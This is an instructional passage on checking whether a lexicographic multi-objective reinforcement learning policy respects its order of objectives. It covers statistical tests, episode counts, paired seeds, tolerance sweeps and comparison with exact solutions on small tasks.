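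Published guidance on multi-objective learning mostly addresses how to compare sets of policies, not how to check whether one policy respects an order. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) explains that multi-objective methods often produce such sets, and surveys metrics for comparing them. One metric, which Dornheim uses, is hypervolume, the volume of outcomes that a set matches or beats, measured from a reference point. For a single policy with two positive returns and a reference point at zero, hypervolume is the product of the returns. In the three-action example it is 50 for b and 495 for c, so c scores higher even though it breaks the order. A builder should instead report the return on each objective separately.

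### A reference value for objective 1

The reference agent uses the same learning method and budget but receives only the first reward. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) recommend setting the budget in steps and trying the same number of settings for every method. If the budget is a number of episodes, an agent that wanders for 9,999 steps in its first episode gets far more experience than one that finishes in 100. A badly tuned reference agent can score too low on objective 1, which makes the lexicographic agent look better than it is. If the lexicographic agent clearly beats the reference on objective 1, the reference agent has not reached the maximum and needs more training or tuning.

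Sometimes the builder already knows the maximum score on an objective. In Qiu and colleagues' navigation task, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step on the map and an episode lasts at most 100 steps, so no policy can score above 100 on objective 1.

To compare the two policies, the builder freezes both, switches off exploration and runs new episodes. In the two-goal test, LPPG-RL scored 4 points below lexicographic PPO on objective 1. A separate calculation from the printed averages and standard deviations gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 7 points for the difference, so the shortfall is probably real. Qiu and colleagues suggest that exploration noise explains it, which could be tested by evaluating the same policies without exploration.

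Test episodes must also be long enough. Patterson and colleagues ran one algorithm on a hill-climbing task with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps per episode. The shorter limits raised the average score and hid the worst runs.

### Why sampling cannot confirm equality

Strict ordering requires the policy's value on objective 1 to equal the maximum exactly, and no number of test episodes can confirm that. Suppose one policy never collides and another collides on average once in a billion episodes. The first ranks higher under the strict order, but the second has a 99.9% chance of completing a million test episodes without a collision. Running more episodes can reveal smaller differences, but a small enough difference can still go unnoticed.

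The builder therefore chooses an acceptable margin before the test, then calculates a confidence interval for the shortfall, which is the reference value minus the lexicographic agent's value. The table uses a margin of 0.01.

| Interval for the shortfall | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −0.002 to 0.006 | equal within the margin |
| 0.003 to 0.006 | a real loss, but within the margin |
| −0.010 to 0.030 | undecided, more data needed |
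| 0.015 to 0.030 | a loss larger than the margin |

The third result should not count as a pass just because the interval includes zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a non-significant result with a wide interval may reflect too little computation rather than equality. In the humanoid test by Qiu and colleagues, LPPG-RL scored 28 points below ordinary PPO on staying upright. The 95% interval for this shortfall, again calculated separately, is about −38 to 94. The test therefore does not establish a loss, but it does not rule out one of 16% either. Ordinary PPO also learned from a weighted sum of all three rewards, so it is not the reference this check needs.

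### How many episodes the comparison takes

Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of an average of $n$ independent returns between 0 and 1, whatever their distribution:

$$P\left(|\bar X-\mu|\ge\varepsilon\right)\le2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $\bar X$ is the average and $\mu$ is the true mean. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives

$$n=\frac{\ln 40}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For returns between 0 and 1, estimating the mean return within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes about 18,400 episodes, and estimating it within 0.001 takes about 1.84 million. Estimating the difference between two policies within 0.01 takes about 36,900 independent episodes of each. If returns range from 0 to 100, estimating the mean within 0.01 takes about 184 million episodes.

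These numbers allow for the worst possible distribution, so fewer episodes are often enough. If the standard deviation of the returns is 0.1, the usual interval based on the normal distribution reaches an accuracy of 0.01 after about 380 episodes. That interval is unreliable if the sample happens to contain none of the rare disasters. For a binary outcome such as a collision, about 3,000 episodes without one are enough to conclude, at 95% confidence, that the collision rate is below 1 in 1,000, because a policy with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of completing them all without a collision.

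### What paired evaluation saves

In a simulator, the builder can run both policies from the same starting states with the same random events, and average the differences. If $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of the two returns and $\rho$ is their correlation, the variance of the average difference over $n$ pairs is

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}{n}$$

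With equal standard deviations, pairing multiplies the number of episodes needed by $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation within pairs. If both standard deviations are 0.3, estimating the difference within 0.01 takes about 6,900 independent episodes of each policy, but only about 690 pairs at a correlation of 0.9. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for correlation, so the interval has to be computed from the observed differences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples those differences with replacement and takes the middle 95% of the resulting averages.

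Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured the variance reduction in an economic simulator by comparing learned tax policies with and without a basic income. The correlations across 22 shared seeds ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. For one measure of wealth inequality, the interval for the effect was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and −0.097 to 0.018 when the analysis ignored pairing. These results come from a single simulator. Compared with independent runs, pairing doesn't reduce variance if the correlation is zero, and it increases variance if the correlation is negative. The environment should also have its own random number stream, because otherwise one policy's random choices can make the environment's random draws differ between the two simulations.

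### Differences between training runs

Running more test episodes gives information about only one trained policy, and another random seed may produce a very different one. Patterson and colleagues give an example in which about 5% of DQN training runs fail badly, so ten runs have a 60% chance of including no failure. They conclude that five runs are almost never enough for a strong claim and that even 30 can be too few. *Position* (2024), a study of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, found that bootstrap intervals needed at least 100 seeds per algorithm and task to be trustworthy.

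*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how the number of seeds relates to the chance of a wrong conclusion. By the standard formula for comparing two averages, each method would need about 40 seeds for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 28 in the humanoid test.

For a safety objective, the worst run may matter more than the average. If 29 independent training runs all meet the requirement on objective 1, the builder can be 95% confident that at least 90% of future runs will too. A builder who trains several policies and keeps the best one should test that policy again on new episodes, because its first score was partly luck.

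### Repeating the training at several tolerances

A sweep over tolerances shows whether the result depends on a false tie. In the three-action example, raising the tolerance from 0 to 0.05 improves objective 2 without lowering objective 1. Raising it to 0.2 improves objective 2 further but lowers objective 1.

If objective 2 jumps when the tolerance is raised, the larger tolerance has probably restored a true tie if objective 1 stays the same, but the filter has admitted a worse action if objective 1 falls. Choosing the tolerance only by its result on objective 2 would give 0.2, which breaks the order.

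Patterson and colleagues suggest testing values of a setting spaced by powers of two, adding more where performance changes sharply, and widening the range if the best value is at the edge of the range. Six tolerances with ten seeds each require 60 training runs. Using the same seeds at every tolerance allows paired comparisons.

### Comparing with an exact solution

Some violations are easier to detect on objective 2 than on objective 1. A policy that takes c one time in five and b otherwise earns an average of 9.98 on objective 1, which is 0.02 below the maximum, and 14 on objective 2. If the noise on objective 1 has a standard deviation of 1, the loss of 0.02 equals two standard errors only after about 10,000 episodes, even if the builder knows the maximum. A policy that is optimal on objective 1 can earn at most 5 on objective 2, and this policy exceeds that limit by 9. If objective 2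 has no noise of its own, that excess equals two standard errors after 16 episodes.

This test requires the exact optimum for objective 2, which the nested planning procedure can find on a small, discretised version of the task. *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (2022) similarly follows earlier work in testing multi-objective learners on problems whose optimal policies are known. The builder runs the same learning code on the small version and makes three comparisons:

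1. The learned Q-values with the exact ones, to find the estimation error and the gap.
2. The learned surviving actions with the exact ones in every state, including states that the policy rarely visits.
3. The learned policy's value on each objective with the optimum. Solving linear equations gives this value without sampling.

Computer arithmetic introduces rounding errors, so the planner should use exact fractions or treat differences below about $10^{-9}$ as ties. Discretisation can also create or remove ties, for example when two routes of slightly different length cover the same number of grid cells. Agreement on the small version is therefore good evidence that the code is correct, but it does not show that the tolerance suits the full task.

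### From symptoms to causes

| Symptom | Likely causes | How to tell | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower objectives never improve | estimation error breaks true ties; or there are no ties | compare the surviving actions with the exact solution | raise the tolerance above the error; if there are no ties, reconsider the strict order |
| Objective 1 slips late in training | the tolerance exceeds the gap; or the multiplier protects a level recorded too early | repeat with a smaller tolerance; compare the recorded level with the reference value | lower the tolerance; record the level again |
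| Multipliers grow without limit | noise set the required level too high; or the tolerance is shrinking to zero | hold the tolerance fixed and see whether growth continues | measure the level again on new episodes; keep a positive tolerance |
| Results change with the seed | noise breaks ties differently; or some runs reach a poor local optimum | see whether the runs also differ on objective 1 | if not, raise the tolerance; if so, explore or train more |
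| The policy oscillates | an action lies on the filter's cut-off; or the policy and multiplier chase each other | record the surviving actions and the multipliers over time | move the tolerance; lower the learning rates and test saved policies separately |

A shortfall on objective 1 can also mean that training is unfinished. LPPG-RL, for example, gives objective 1 fewer updates than the reference agent does. Training both agents for longer helps distinguish slow learning from a wrongly admitted action, because the shortfall should shrink only if slow learning caused it.

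### A safe final policy and safe training

All these checks concern the policy at the end of training, which is also the only policy that the algorithms of Skalse and colleagues aim to make safe. Earlier policies can be unsafe. In the navigation experiments by Qiu and colleagues, the agent was driving through the obstacle and off the map after 10,000 steps, but by the end of training it had found a way round the obstacle.

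Builders should report violations during training separately from the final violation rate. If an agent collides in 30% of its first 10,000 episodes and never again, its final collision rate is zero, but it has collided in 3,000 episodes. Those collisions would be unacceptable on a real road, even though they only use up computing time in a simulator.

Some methods, such as constrained policy optimisation, which Skalse and colleagues cite, aim to stay safe while learning by using estimates of each update's effect on cost to restrict it. Qiu and colleagues note that this method relies on accurate estimates, which an agent is unlikely to have at the start. A fixed rule at the top of the order, like the one that excluded impossible lane changes in the driving experiments, works from the first step because the agent does not have to learn it.

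If the agent keeps learning after deployment, a test with exploration switched off does not measure the effect of its random actions. At an exploration rate of 5%, a 100-step episode contains five such actions on average.
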